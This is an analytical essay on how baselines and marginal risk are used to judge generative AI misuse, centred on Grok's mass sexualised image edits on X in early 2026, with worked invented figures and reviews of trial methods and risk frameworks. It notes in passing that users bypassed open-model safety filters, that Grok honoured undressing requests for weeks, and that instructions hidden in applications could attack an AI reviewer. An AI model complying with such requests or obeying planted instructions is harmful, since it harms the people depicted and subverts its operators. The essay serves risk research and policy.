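# Counterfactual Baselines in Arguments about the Misuse of Generative AI

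## What a baseline is and why misuse arguments need one

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio and video, and some people use them to harm others by faking sexual pictures of people they know, running propaganda accounts or looking for help with weapons. To say how much harm a model adds, an analyst has to compare the world with the model to a baseline, which is the world without it. One analyst's baseline includes Photoshop, while another's includes a search engine, a skilled forger or a rival company's chatbot. The same model can therefore seem to add a lot of harm compared with one baseline and almost none compared with another.

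A dispute from early 2026 shows how this happens. At the end of December 2025 the social network X gave its users a way to edit pictures on the site, in one click, with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Users turned it on photographs of women, and sometimes of children, and asked it to remove their clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made in eleven days and estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualised. (The Center, a campaigning research group, counted swimwear as sexualised. It did not see the users' prompts, so it could not tell how many of the people in the pictures had agreed to them.)

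*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports the view of Imran Ahmed, chief executive of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, that nudifying tools existed before Grok but none had its distribution, ease of use or place inside a large platform. A commentator for The Spectator Australia also disapproved of the images but asked why X should be the scapegoat, since they had been "fairly easy" to make with other chatbots or photo-editors until those too added safeguards (*Is there a free-speech defense of Grok’s deepfakes?*, 2026).

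Neither Ahmed nor the Spectator's commentator disputes what Grok did, but they use different baselines. Ahmed compares it with a world in which digitally undressing a stranger took a separate tool and came with no audience. By that comparison, Grok is responsible for most of the flood of images. The commentator compares it with a world in which the same picture was already easy to get, and by that comparison Grok mostly changed where it appeared.

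Once the baselines are stated, facts can bear on the argument. The photography magazine Capture, in *X (formally Twitter) allows in-app Grok AI image manipulation* (2026), notes that the Photoshop techniques had existed for years but remained niche skills. Tech Policy Press, in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco*, adds that Photoshop does not publish what its user makes, whereas Grok posts its output straight to a social network. So even with Photoshop as the baseline, Grok saves labour and extends reach. The Spectator's own wording also weakens its comparison a little. If the other chatbots had since added safeguards, the comparison was partly with tools of the past, so the baseline depends on the date chosen.

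Specialists had a third baseline. DiResta and Szóka (2026), in *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability*, write that experts had expected fake nudes to come mainly from open-source models and to circulate in underground or encrypted chats. Their baseline therefore already included many fake nudes, but not in the public replies to a woman's own posts.

### The terms

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, in this case, if the model had not been available. Anyone who says a model "caused" some amount of misuse is making such a claim, even if they don't state it.

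Risk is usually defined as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Marginal risk is the risk with the model minus the risk under a stated baseline. Total risk, sometimes called absolute risk, is all the risk of a given kind, whatever its source. The two can support different policies. For example, a kind of abuse can be so widespread that total risk is high, while any one new model adds almost nothing to it.

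Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the baseline tools. Researchers usually measure it in a trial in which one group uses the model and another uses, for example, only the internet. Uplift is only one factor in marginal risk, because a model might make a would-be attacker much better at a task that wasn't what was stopping them.

Substitution occurs when offenders turn to another tool because the first is restricted. The more they do this, the less the restriction achieves. The Grok case has a small example within a single company. In January, X limited image creation through Grok's public account to paying users, then barred edits that put real people in revealing clothing, and the number of images fell. But Conger and colleagues reported that people could still generate sexual content in private on Grok's separate app and website, which the restrictions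 did not cover. Nobody has counted how many people moved there.

The same problem affects the most striking number in their article. Grok posted 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about fourteen times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before. This comparison has a baseline, but it measures the growth of Grok's output, and some of the new users may have come from other tools.

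An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and alter. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor how they use the model or recall it. Most of the vocabulary above entered AI policy through an argument about these models.

### How "marginal risk" became a standard term

People worried about the misuse of generative AI before the current vocabulary for discussing it existed. In the 2010s people were using face-swapping programs to make fake sexual images, and by 2020 a bot on Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images. The concern extended to text in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a family of four language models. OpenAI released the models in stages, from smallest to largest, finishing in November, mainly because it feared large-scale disinformation. It found no evidence of misuse during that time.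 If it had found some, the next question would have been how much of the same propaganda people would have written without GPT-2.

Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, was one of the first text-to-image models available to the general public. Its maker, Stability AI, had built in filters against pornography, but users easily bypassed them because the model's weights were public. Pornographic images, some resembling real people who had not consented, spread across the internet. In March 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers under a non-commercial licence, and someone leaked the weights almost immediately. Two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to complain. By the end of that year, a US executive order had required the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of open weights, and European negotiators had partly exempted open models from the AI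 Act.

One side of this dispute showed that an open language model could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, and the other replied that the same information was on the public internet. Both were right, but neither point is enough to determine how much danger the model adds.

In February 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed marginal risk as a solution in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They defined it as the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond closed models or pre-existing technologies such as web search. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes marginal risk as a central concept in many analyses and cites the 2024 paper for it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes danger thresholds that would apply across companies, and its risk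 models likewise separate the harm expected without AI from the harm that AI adds.

### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues borrowed their method from threat modelling in computer security. They analyze a misuse claim in six steps. One of their two worked examples, using AI to find security flaws in software automatically, shows what each step involves.

1. Identify the threat: the misuse, the people who would commit it and the resources they have. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to states.
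2. Describe the existing risk without open models. Attackers have long had "fuzzing" tools, which throw unexpected input at a program until it breaks, and free kits such as Metasploit.
3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations layer their security so that one flaw does not open everything, and many pay outsiders to report bugs.
4. Give the evidence of marginal risk, meaning what open models add after steps 2 and 3. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for flaws with open models.
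5. Judge how easily society can defend against the new risk. Defenders can use the models too, and language models had already widened the coverage of a popular fuzzing tool.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools, that they invest in using them, and that improving models do not tip the balance towards attackers.

A baseline includes existing defences as well as the tools people already have, though the defences are often forgotten. If an email filter catches scam messages no matter who or what wrote them, counting the extra messages a model writes overstates the harm it adds.

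The February 2024 assessment found a low marginal risk from automated flaw-finding. Two years later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks and described AI agents that find previously unknown flaws. Because the sixth step puts the assumptions in writing, a later reader can see which of them to check again.

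Kapoor and colleagues reached a different result in their other worked example, non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a person, real or faked, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. They found "considerable marginal risk" even though people had long used Photoshop for this purpose. "Marginal" here means "added", so a marginal risk can be large, although the word suggests "negligible" in everyday English.

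### What the review of earlier studies found

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies against the six steps, one for each kind of misuse: personalised email scams, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, NCII and child sexual abuse material (CSAM, imagery that depicts the sexual abuse or sexualisation of children). They judged six of the seven incomplete.

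The gaps in misuse arguments tend to be in the comparison with a baseline. A 2023 paper by Gopal and colleagues on pandemic agents did not compare what a model could tell people with what they could find online. Musser's 2023 paper showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write but did not estimate the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably the larger expense. Lakatos, writing about "undressing" services the same year, linked their growth to open models but did not compare those models with closed ones or with Photoshop.

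The complete study was by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff in 2023, on CSAM. Its starting point was that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined. It covered existing defences, such as criminal law and platforms' databases of known images, and then described what open models would add to the problem, including more work for moderators and police. It also discussed how well further defences might work and what remained uncertain.

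The score of six out of seven does not describe the whole literature, because Kapoor and colleagues picked one study per misuse. They did not require the studies to compare open models with anything, so some of the six were judged against a standard those studies had never set out to meet. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but is insufficient on its own to show that open models increase the risk. Nor does a missing comparison show that the marginal risk is low, since it leaves that risk unknown. Several of the paper's 25 authors also worked for organisations that build or host open models, among them Meta and Hugging Face. That does not make the framework wrong, but its demand for evidence of added harm falls on the critics of release.

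### What the framework leaves open

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the six steps cannot determine whether a model should be released. The framework offers no way to weigh added risk against added benefit, and it leaves out the benefits lost by keeping a model closed. It covers known kinds of misuse but not those nobody has thought of yet. It can also show that a defence needs several parties to act together, such as model developers, social networks and the sites where people share customised models, but it cannot make them do so.

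The paper also leaves the choice of baseline to the analyst. The baseline can be "pre-existing technologies, closed models, or other relevant reference points", including hypothetical ones, such as the same model kept on a company's own servers instead of released for download. Two people can therefore follow all six steps honestly, choose different baselines, and disagree about Grok.

The most widely circulated official definition now leaves the same room for interpretation. Bengio and colleagues, whose report had advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, define marginal risk counterfactually, as the amount by which a model's deployment or release raises risk above the level that "existing models or other technologies" have already created. This is broader than the 2024 wording because it covers closed models as well as open ones and is not limited to deliberate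 misuse. It also includes "existing models" in the baseline, so the baseline rises with every release. Bengio and colleagues warn that, as a result, a series of small increases, each acceptable when judged alone, can add up to a large rise in total risk.

Analysts accordingly speak of pre-AI baselines, which leave modern generative AI out, and post-AI baselines, which include the models already available. The ones in common use are these:

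- Photo-editing software such as Photoshop, for sexual deepfakes.
- Cheap fakes (misleading media that rely on simple means, such as a false caption or a change of speed) and ordinary lies, for election deepfakes.
- Human writers, for propaganda.
- Web search, for dangerous knowledge.
- The abuse material already in circulation and the existing workload of the police, for AI-generated CSAM.
- Closed models, whose developers can monitor users and cut them off, for the release of open weights.
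- Open-weight models that anyone can already download, for whatever model comes next.
- The same model with a narrower release or with one feature switched off, for decisions about safeguards.
- The days before a launch, for before-and-after counts like the one for Grok.
- Nothing at all, which is the unspoken baseline whenever someone quotes a bare total, such as 3 million images, as the harm a model has done.

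## How to calculate the harm a model adds

To work out what a model adds, an analyst has to estimate the harm both with the model and under the baseline. For misuse that many people commit many times over, such as making fake sexual images, the harm is roughly the product of five numbers:

H = N × a × m × (1 − d) × h

Here N is the number of would-be offenders, a is the share of them who act, m is the number of items each person who acts makes, d is the share of items that defences stop, and h is the average harm from an item that gets through. Marginal harm is H with the model minus H without it.

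A new tool can change any of these numbers. An easier tool raises a, because people who lacked the skill can now act, and a faster one raises m. If moderators can't keep up with the extra material, d falls. Because the formula multiplies these numbers, modest changes in several of them combine into a large one. An argument about how realistic the fakes are concerns only h, so it can leave out most of the effect.

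*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) combines the number of attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that each step of the attack succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. Its baseline is an attacker who uses little or no AI. Experts then estimate how AI would change each number. Because they are unsure, the method keeps their estimates as ranges and repeatedly draws random values from them to produce a spread of possible totals.

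*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) calculates the harm an AI assistant adds by subtracting the expected damage without the assistant from the expected damage with it. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release.) The calculation assumes a fixed number of attempts each year, so it includes harm from making attempts more likely to succeed but leaves out harm from people who try only because the assistant exists.

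Some analysts use a ratio instead of a difference. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as the probability that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the probability at baseline. By that measure, the best AI of the time helped attackers in all but two of the paper's scenarios if defences did not improve. But a ratio doesn't show the absolute increase. An attacker whose chances rise from one in a million to ten in a million has the same efficacy uplift as one whose chances rise from 5% to 50%.

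### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented, and real estimates of the number of sexual deepfakes are much rougher. Suppose 10,000 people in some country want to make a fake nude of someone they know. The number of fakes they make in a year depends on the tool they have.

| Tool | Share who act (a) | Fakes each makes (m) | Total fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing software | 2% | 1 | 200 |
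| Older face-swap app | 5% | 2 | 1,000 |
| One-click generator | 20% | 5 | 10,000 |

Suppose for now that defences stop nothing and every fake does the same harm, so counting fakes is enough. The generator then adds 9,800 fakes if the baseline is editing software and 9,000 if it is the app.

Only 500 people acted when the app was the best tool available, and 2,000 do now, so most of the generator's users would have made nothing before. Comparing one picture from each tool does not show this. If the pictures are equally convincing, the comparison suggests that the generator adds nothing. The remark that people could always do this in Photoshop has the same problem. It may be true of h, but it leaves out a and m, which account for the whole increase in harm in this example.

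Now suppose a rival company has an equally good generator. If the first company withdrew its product, 90% of the output would move to the rival, and the remaining users would give up. Offenders would still make 9,000 of the 10,000 fakes, so the first company's generator adds only 1,000. The 90% is the figure most open to dispute, because it depends on whether offenders know of the rival and how easily they can switch.

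If both companies withdrew their products, people would go back to the app and make 1,000 fakes, which is 9,000 fewer. But the companies' separate margins add up to only 1,000. The first company's margin is 1,000, and the rival's is zero because nobody in the example was using the rival's product. If the users were split evenly between the two products, each withdrawal would remove 500 fakes, and the margins would still add up to 1,000. The total falls short of 9,000 because each margin is calculated with the other product still available. Each company can therefore truthfully report that its own product adds little to the problem, even though the two products together have made it ten times larger.

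Defences also affect the result. Suppose moderators can review 1,500 items a year and remove every fake they review. With only the app available, they could remove all 1,000 fakes. With the generator on the market, they could remove only 1,500 of the 10,000 fakes, so 8,500 would get through. In the formula, d falls from 100% to 15%.

This also changes how much the baseline matters. The moderators would have caught all 200 fakes made with editing software too, so the generator adds 8,500 unreviewed fakes under either baseline. The rival still matters as before, because 7,500 fakes would get through instead of 8,500 if the first company withdrew. The company's margin is still 1,000, but all of those fakes now reach their audience and do their full damage because the moderators have no time to review them. Extra fakes did no lasting damage while the moderators had time to spare.

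### What a trial can estimate

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model. Those without it, the control arm, use whatever tools the researchers allow, and those tools are the trial's baseline. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from those who don't, for instance in skill or motivation, and those differences could otherwise explain a gap in the results.

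*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a template for reporting a trial's findings, with slots for the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the counterfactual and the period of the study. A claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes further than the evidence. For example, "AI makes novices better at hacking" leaves out which AI, which novices and what they would have used instead.

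Choosing the counterfactual baseline is difficult. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies. Some of those studies gave the control group only a basic internet search or other non-AI tools, while others gave it human experts or different software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete long before Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so the measured effect of Copilot depends on whether the control group keeps autocomplete. Two sound trials of the same model can therefore find different uplift just because their control groups had different resources.

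Researchers also struggle to keep AI out of the control arm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that some trials limit the control arm to online resources of the "2023 level". But search engines now build AI into their results, AI has written some of the pages they find, and participants can consult a chatbot at home. This tends to improve the control arm's results, so trials that claim a pre-AI baseline tend to understate uplift.

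The biggest limitation of trials for studying misuse is that researchers choose who attempts the task. They can't recruit real attackers, so they use stand-ins such as students or professionals, whose motives and limits are different. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) expects most laboratory studies to rely on college students who already have high motivation and some knowledge of AI. In the invented example, a trial could estimate how many images a person makes in an hour, or how good the images are. But everyone in both arms has agreed to attempt the task, so the trial would put a at 100% in both and miss the jump from 5% to 20%. It can't estimate N either, since the researchers chose the number of participants.

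A trial can measure how many of its participants use a model when offered one. The guidelines separate the effect of being offered a model from its effect on those who used it. This can help an employer decide whether to buy AI for its staff, but the share of students who open a chatbot when a researcher offers one is a poor guide to the share of offenders who would.

Usually d is missing too, because a laboratory has no moderators, police or suspicious neighbours. Field experiments can include some of these obstacles. In a study published in 2023, Kreps and Kriner sent letters by human and AI writers to 7,132 US state legislators, whose offices answered the AI letters only slightly less often. The office staff could ignore or reject the letters, which is part of what d measures. But the researchers decided to send the letters and how many, so the result can't show how many people would flood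 a legislator's office with letters if writing them were free.

A trial tests one model with one group of people at one time. A person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that readers confuse how well people use AI for a task now with how well they would use a newly launched model after several years of practice. Researchers also usually have to restrict participants to one or a few routes to the goal, so finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the others.

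### Why one person's access changes results for others

The usual analysis of a trial assumes that one participant's result does not depend on what another participant received. Misuse often breaks this assumption. A person with a generator can make fakes for friends who don't have one, or give others the idea by posting them. Classmates and coworkers share tips. Less obviously, participants can affect one another through moderators, who have a fixed number of hours, so people who post a lot leave them less time for everyone else's posts.

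The invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose that a researcher gave the generator to a random half of the 10,000 people and left the rest with the app. The generator group would make 5,000 fakes and the app group 500. If the moderators reviewed a random 1,500 of the 5,500, about 73% of each group's fakes would go unreviewed, or roughly 3,640 from the generator group and 360 from the app group. The researcher would subtract the second number from the first, double the difference to cover all 10,000 people, and conclude that the generator adds about 6,500 unreviewed fakes.

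The true figure is 8,500. The trial underestimates it, partly because the generator group swamped the moderators, which let the app group's 360 fakes through. Moderators would have caught all of those fakes in a country without the generator. The trial also had only about half as many fakes as there would be if everyone had the generator, so moderators caught a larger share of them.

The guidelines advise researchers to match the unit they randomise to the way people affect one another, for example by assigning whole schools instead of single pupils. This helps when the influence stays inside a school, but it would not help with moderators whose work covers a whole platform.

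### What before-and-after counts can estimate

Real-world counts include the people whom trials leave out. If the number of fakes on a platform rises from 1,000 a year to 10,000, the new total includes every fake made by people who would never have bothered with the old app. A count therefore measures volume, but it does not show what caused the change. If the rival's generator had launched in the same month, the count would still have risen by 9,000, but the first company's generator would have added only 1,000 of that. The figure for Grok, a fourteenfold rise in images, has the same weakness.

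The data are also patchy. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that some developers publish high-level, anonymised usage statistics, but that disclosure is limited overall. AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports.

A phased release gives better evidence than a simple count. Suppose a platform switches on an image tool in one country in March and in a similar country in June. Between February and April, reports of fakes rise by 300 in the first country and by 50 in the second. If the two countries would otherwise have changed alike, the tool added 250 reports in the first. Economists call this method "difference in differences". One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought the method was underused, because companies often release products in stages anyway. But people in the first country can use the tool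 to make fakes of people in the second, which raises reports there and makes the estimate too low.

### Putting the kinds of evidence in order: PPOu

Each kind of study covers only part of the formula, so analysts need a way to combine them. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) arranges the evidence about a particular misuse of a particular system in the three stages it is named after.

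Plausibility is whether the system can do the harmful task at all, even once. Testers usually check this by red-teaming, which means acting as an attacker. One success shows that the misuse is possible, but a failure doesn't rule it out, because a better prompt or an added tool might have worked, and nobody knows how much testing is enough.

Testers need a baseline at the performance stage, when they measure how well, how cheaply and how reliably the system does the task. Goldstein and Sastry argue that offenders have little reason to choose a system that is no better than the alternatives. In cybersecurity, they suggest comparing the system with specialist software, one person using that software, or a large team of people and machines. The right comparison depends on what the testers are worried about. Those who fear fully automated attacks should compare the system with human experts,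 while those interested in one narrow function should compare it with the existing program for that function.

The observed use stage covers whether people misuse the system, who they are, what they use it for and how often. The evidence comes from developers' monitoring, journalists, open-source investigators and incident databases. This evidence can correct wrong guesses about who the offenders are. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that the Soviets would break into American networks if the source code for encryption became public. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide from the police.

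Because offenders hide, the cases that investigators find may differ from those they miss. If they do, collecting more public cases can make the bias worse.

Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge that their framework covers only misuses that somebody has thought of, and mostly those in which a person operates the system, so it has little on AI agents that act by themselves. They also note that it describes a tidy sequence, while in practice an incident can send testers back to the start. A further gap is that only the performance stage includes a comparison. Observed use shows what people did with the system but not what the same people would have done without it, so direct evidence of misuse can still leave the marginal harm unknown.

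### Relative assessment: MARIA and GAMAB

Some analysts try to measure the difference between two systems without measuring the harm from either. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, propose this in *MARIA* for organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI. They do so because the right answer is often unavailable. It may be unknowable, arrive years late, cost too much to establish or be in files that nobody will release. For example, a court that keeps a defendant in jail never learns what the defendant would have done if released.

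MARIA uses the usual definition of marginal risk but scores risks such as safety, fairness, privacy and cost separately. It gives evaluators three ways to compare two systems. They can test how predictable each one is, for instance by repeating or rewording the input. They can measure capability through benchmarks and efficiency. Or they can have the systems compete in automatically scored games, such as one in which each tries to change the other's stated beliefs. One system beats the other only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Otherwise the evaluators call the two incomparable, which is more honest than combining nine kinds of risk into one number.

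Chen and colleagues tried the method on an organisation that scores applications with two human reviewers and calls in a third if they disagree too much. They examined the effects of replacing one of the two with AI. The AI's scores were stable when it repeated a review, but it agreed with the humans less than they agreed with each other, and its scores might slightly favour large suppliers. Using AI saved time but created new ways to attack the process, such as hiding instructions to the AI inside an application. The trial covered only the first two of the method's four phases.

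MARIA assumes, without testing, that the existing process carries acceptable risk. It also assumes that the AI brings no new kind of risk large enough to overwhelm existing safeguards, but whether it does is one of the things an analyst of misuse most wants to find out. Its measures suit an AI that reviews applications better than one that people misuse. For example, MARIA treats a more predictable system as less risky, but a generator that produces a convincing fake every time is more dangerous than one that often fails. It also has no counterpart to N or a, because an organisation decides how many applications the AI will review, whereas nobody decides how many people will misuse a generator.

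Regulators used baselines in this way long before generative AI. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good". *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites it as an example of marginal risk in an established industry. Under GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe as the existing one. A railway replacing its signalling, for example, has to show that the new equipment is no more dangerous than the old, but not that it meets an absolute standard.

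Other industries set absolute limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite British nuclear regulation, which treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, regardless of how risky older plants were. They also describe a principle related to GAMAB, "globally at least equivalent", which lets an operator accept more risk in one place if it reduces risk by at least as much elsewhere.

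GAMAB works well for signalling partly because new equipment replaces the old, so about the same number of trains depend on it. When a new image generator comes out, people can still use Photoshop, the face-swap app and the rival generator. In the invented example, the first company's generator is exactly as dangerous per user as its rival and would pass a test that compared the two products, but the country would still have 1,000 more fakes than if the rival had been the only generator on the market.

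## Photoshop as the baseline for sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people, made with AI. A common response to concerns about them is that people could always make such fakes in Photoshop. In terms of the formula for harm, the argument is that without the generator there would be about as many fakes, each about as harmful.

Much of the comparison with Photoshop is sound. Faked sexual pictures are far older than AI, and *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) traces them from caricatures through darkroom composites to Photoshop. Offenders didn't have to learn the software themselves. On one board of the anonymous forum 4chan, people post a picture of someone and ask strangers to sexualise it, in the past with Photoshop and more recently with AI. The result humiliates the person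 pictured whichever program was used. Proponents also argue that once everyone knows how easy pictures are to fake, viewers will stop believing them and fakes will lose much of their power.

Jess Weatherbed, a reporter at The Verge, wrote the best-known reply in 2024, *Hello, you're here because you said AI image editing was just like Photoshop*. Her example, which isn't sexual, is making someone look like a drug user. To do this in Photoshop, she writes, a forger has to get desktop software, find pictures of drugs taken at the right angle and in the right light, cut them out and match the colours, shadows and reflections. A colleague of hers got the same result on a Google phone by tapping part of a photo and typing what should appear there. Weatherbed thinks the effort Photoshop required also protected viewers, who could trust most pictures because fakes were rare. She also disputes that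 society coped well with Photoshop. Magazines used it to slim down their cover stars, including Kate Winslet without her knowledge, and to promote body shapes that nobody has.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, objected that this amounts to reserving photo manipulation for rich and well-educated people and corporations. He added that if people no longer trust pictures, they never should have trusted them.

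Downes has a point about ordinary photo editing. The price of software and the years of practice it required kept out hobbyists as well as forgers, and most people who can now edit a photo do nothing wrong with it. But his point doesn't apply to sexual fakes, because a company can give everyone a photo editor that blocks requests to undress strangers, and the block deprives no one, rich or poor, of anything they were entitled to.

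The question of trust also matters less here, for both Weatherbed and Downes. When people used Grok to undress women on X, they typed the request in public and the picture appeared underneath, so viewers could see that it was fake. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports that Maddie, a 23-year-old student, had posted a picture of herself with her boyfriend in a bar. One stranger had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and another had it replace the bikini with dental floss. Even though the pictures were clearly fake, she felt "hopeless, helpless and just disgusted".

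### Skill, time, cost, likeness and reach

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) lists four steps an offender had to go through before Grok: get a suitable tool, find and upload pictures of the victim, make the fake in private, and post it somewhere else. Each step deterred some people.

Besides Photoshop, Grok can be compared with fine-tuned image models and "nudify" websites. Since 2022 people have been able to fine-tune an open-weight image model, which means training it a little further on pictures of one person until it can draw that person in any scene. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found almost 35,000 such models on two public websites, with about 15 million downloads in total. "Nudify" websites charge a fee to make the person in an uploaded photo appear nude. The table compares all four tools.

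| Tool | Skill and time | Cost | Pictures needed | Where the result goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoshop | Practice in cutting out, blending and lighting, and a good deal of time for each picture | $263.88 a year in 2024, though free editors exist | A photo of the victim and a body that matches it | Nowhere until the user posts it |
| Fine-tuned open model | About 15 minutes to make the model, then a typed description for each picture | Free to download, but making one takes a graphics card with 24 GB of memory | About 20, or none if someone has already shared a model of the victim | Nowhere until the user posts it |
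| Nudify website | An upload | A fee | One | Nowhere until the user posts it |
| Grok on X, up to 9 January 2026 | One typed sentence | Free | One, often already on X | A public reply, usually to the victim's own post |

Photoshop does well on likeness, because the face in the fake is the victim's real face, but it does badly on everything else. As the last column shows, Photoshop and even the nudify websites left the offender to find an audience for the fake. With Grok, the offender no longer had to do so. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that 95% of the posts calling on Grok in its sample were replies to other people's posts.

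Easier tools also change who the victims are. A forger who spends hours on a picture has reason to choose a celebrity many people want to see. Hawkins and colleagues found deepfake models of Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and of the 2,000 models they examined closely, 96% depicted women. (It is hard to estimate harm from the 15 million downloads they report, since one person might use a model to make thousands of pictures and another might never open it.) On 4chan's request board, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that posters often described the victims as their girlfriends, wives, coworkers and classmates.

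### The stage between Photoshop and Stable Diffusion

Modern image generators displaced AI programs that came after Photoshop, rather than Photoshop itself. Each of these programs could do one thing, such as put one person's face on another's body. They were not foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. The Telegram bot of 2020 was also a program of this kind. Reddit banned a forum for such fakes, and within a week someone had opened a replacement website, MrDeepfakes. At its peak in 2023, MrDeepfakes held 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people, according to academic researchers whom Conger and colleagues cite.

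To estimate what Stable Diffusion or Grok added, an analyst should therefore subtract the output of face-swapping programs as well as that of Photoshop. The newer model looks less harmful against this baseline, so its defenders have a stronger argument if they include face-swapping programs than if they point only to Photoshop.

Even the stronger one fails as a defense of Grok. The Star reports that Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour on Grok's account over one day in January 2026. At that rate, Grok would have passed the Telegram bot's total of 100,000 images in about fifteen hours. The comparison is rough because many of Grok's images were suggestive but not nude.

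### Why Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues count Photoshop, face-swapping and the Telegram bot as existing risk, and still find that open models add a considerable marginal risk. They also found the existing defences weak. The software ran on ordinary computers and had already spread widely. Social networks could remove the pictures, and the nonprofit Stop NCII coordinated the removal of known images across sites, but both defences work only once a fake exists.

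Kapoor and colleagues then ask what open models add. One person with some skill can fine-tune a model on a particular woman and share it, and people with no skill can then make as many sexual images of her as they like. A closed model's developer can block such requests, but users can easily get round blocks in an open one. By early 2024 there had been several documented cases of people using open models for this. New defences looked hard to build, because good image models already ran on an iPhone or a MacBook, but Kapoor and colleagues thought websites could stop hosting models of specific people. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies behind sexual deepfakes, cites a 404 Media report that Civitai, the main site for these models, banned content depicting real people in May 2025.

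The same six steps gave a low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws. Age doesn't explain the different results, since both kinds of misuse are old. One difference is that hackers already had free tools that automated much of the search, while Photoshop had never automated making a nude. Defenders can also use the same models to check their own software, but an image generator gives a woman no protection against deepfakes.

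Kapoor and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, and it is weakest on quantity. They say people had made "vast amounts" of such imagery with open models, but they cite reported incidents rather than a count, so the size of the margin is a judgement. The Grok case has also tested the contrast they draw with closed models. xAI generated those pictures on its own servers and could have refused the requests, but for weeks it mostly didn't. Kapoor and colleagues had themselves warned against assuming that a closed release is safer without checking its safeguards.

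### The Grok episode

Grok could publicly undress people in photos well before the surge. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* also cites a May 2025 headline from 404 Media that Grok would "Remove Her Clothes" on X. In August, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok's website, and according to AI Forensics, requests to undress people on X escalated throughout December. On 29 December, X gave users a feature for altering real photos, Newswav reported. Two days later, Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini, made with Grok, and one of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it, and interest rose sharply.

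Several groups then tried to count the sexualised images, with results that look further apart than they are.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, in 20,000 images | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children, in 20,000 images | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
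| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women, in 525,000 images | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million posted in nine days |
| Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the Center's figure and gives the underlying count as 12,995 of the 20,000 images. With a random sample that large, chance would shift the total of 3 million by only about 30,000 either way. The definition of a sexualized image and the way images were sorted affect the total much more. The Center counted children (about 23,000 of the total) and men as well as women, which explains part of the gap between its total and the estimate of 1.8 million.

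Counting swimwear inflates the Center's total with jokes like Musk's and pictures of people who don't exist. But "put her in a bikini" was one of the standard ways to ask Grok to undress someone, so leaving it out would have missed a large part of the abuse.

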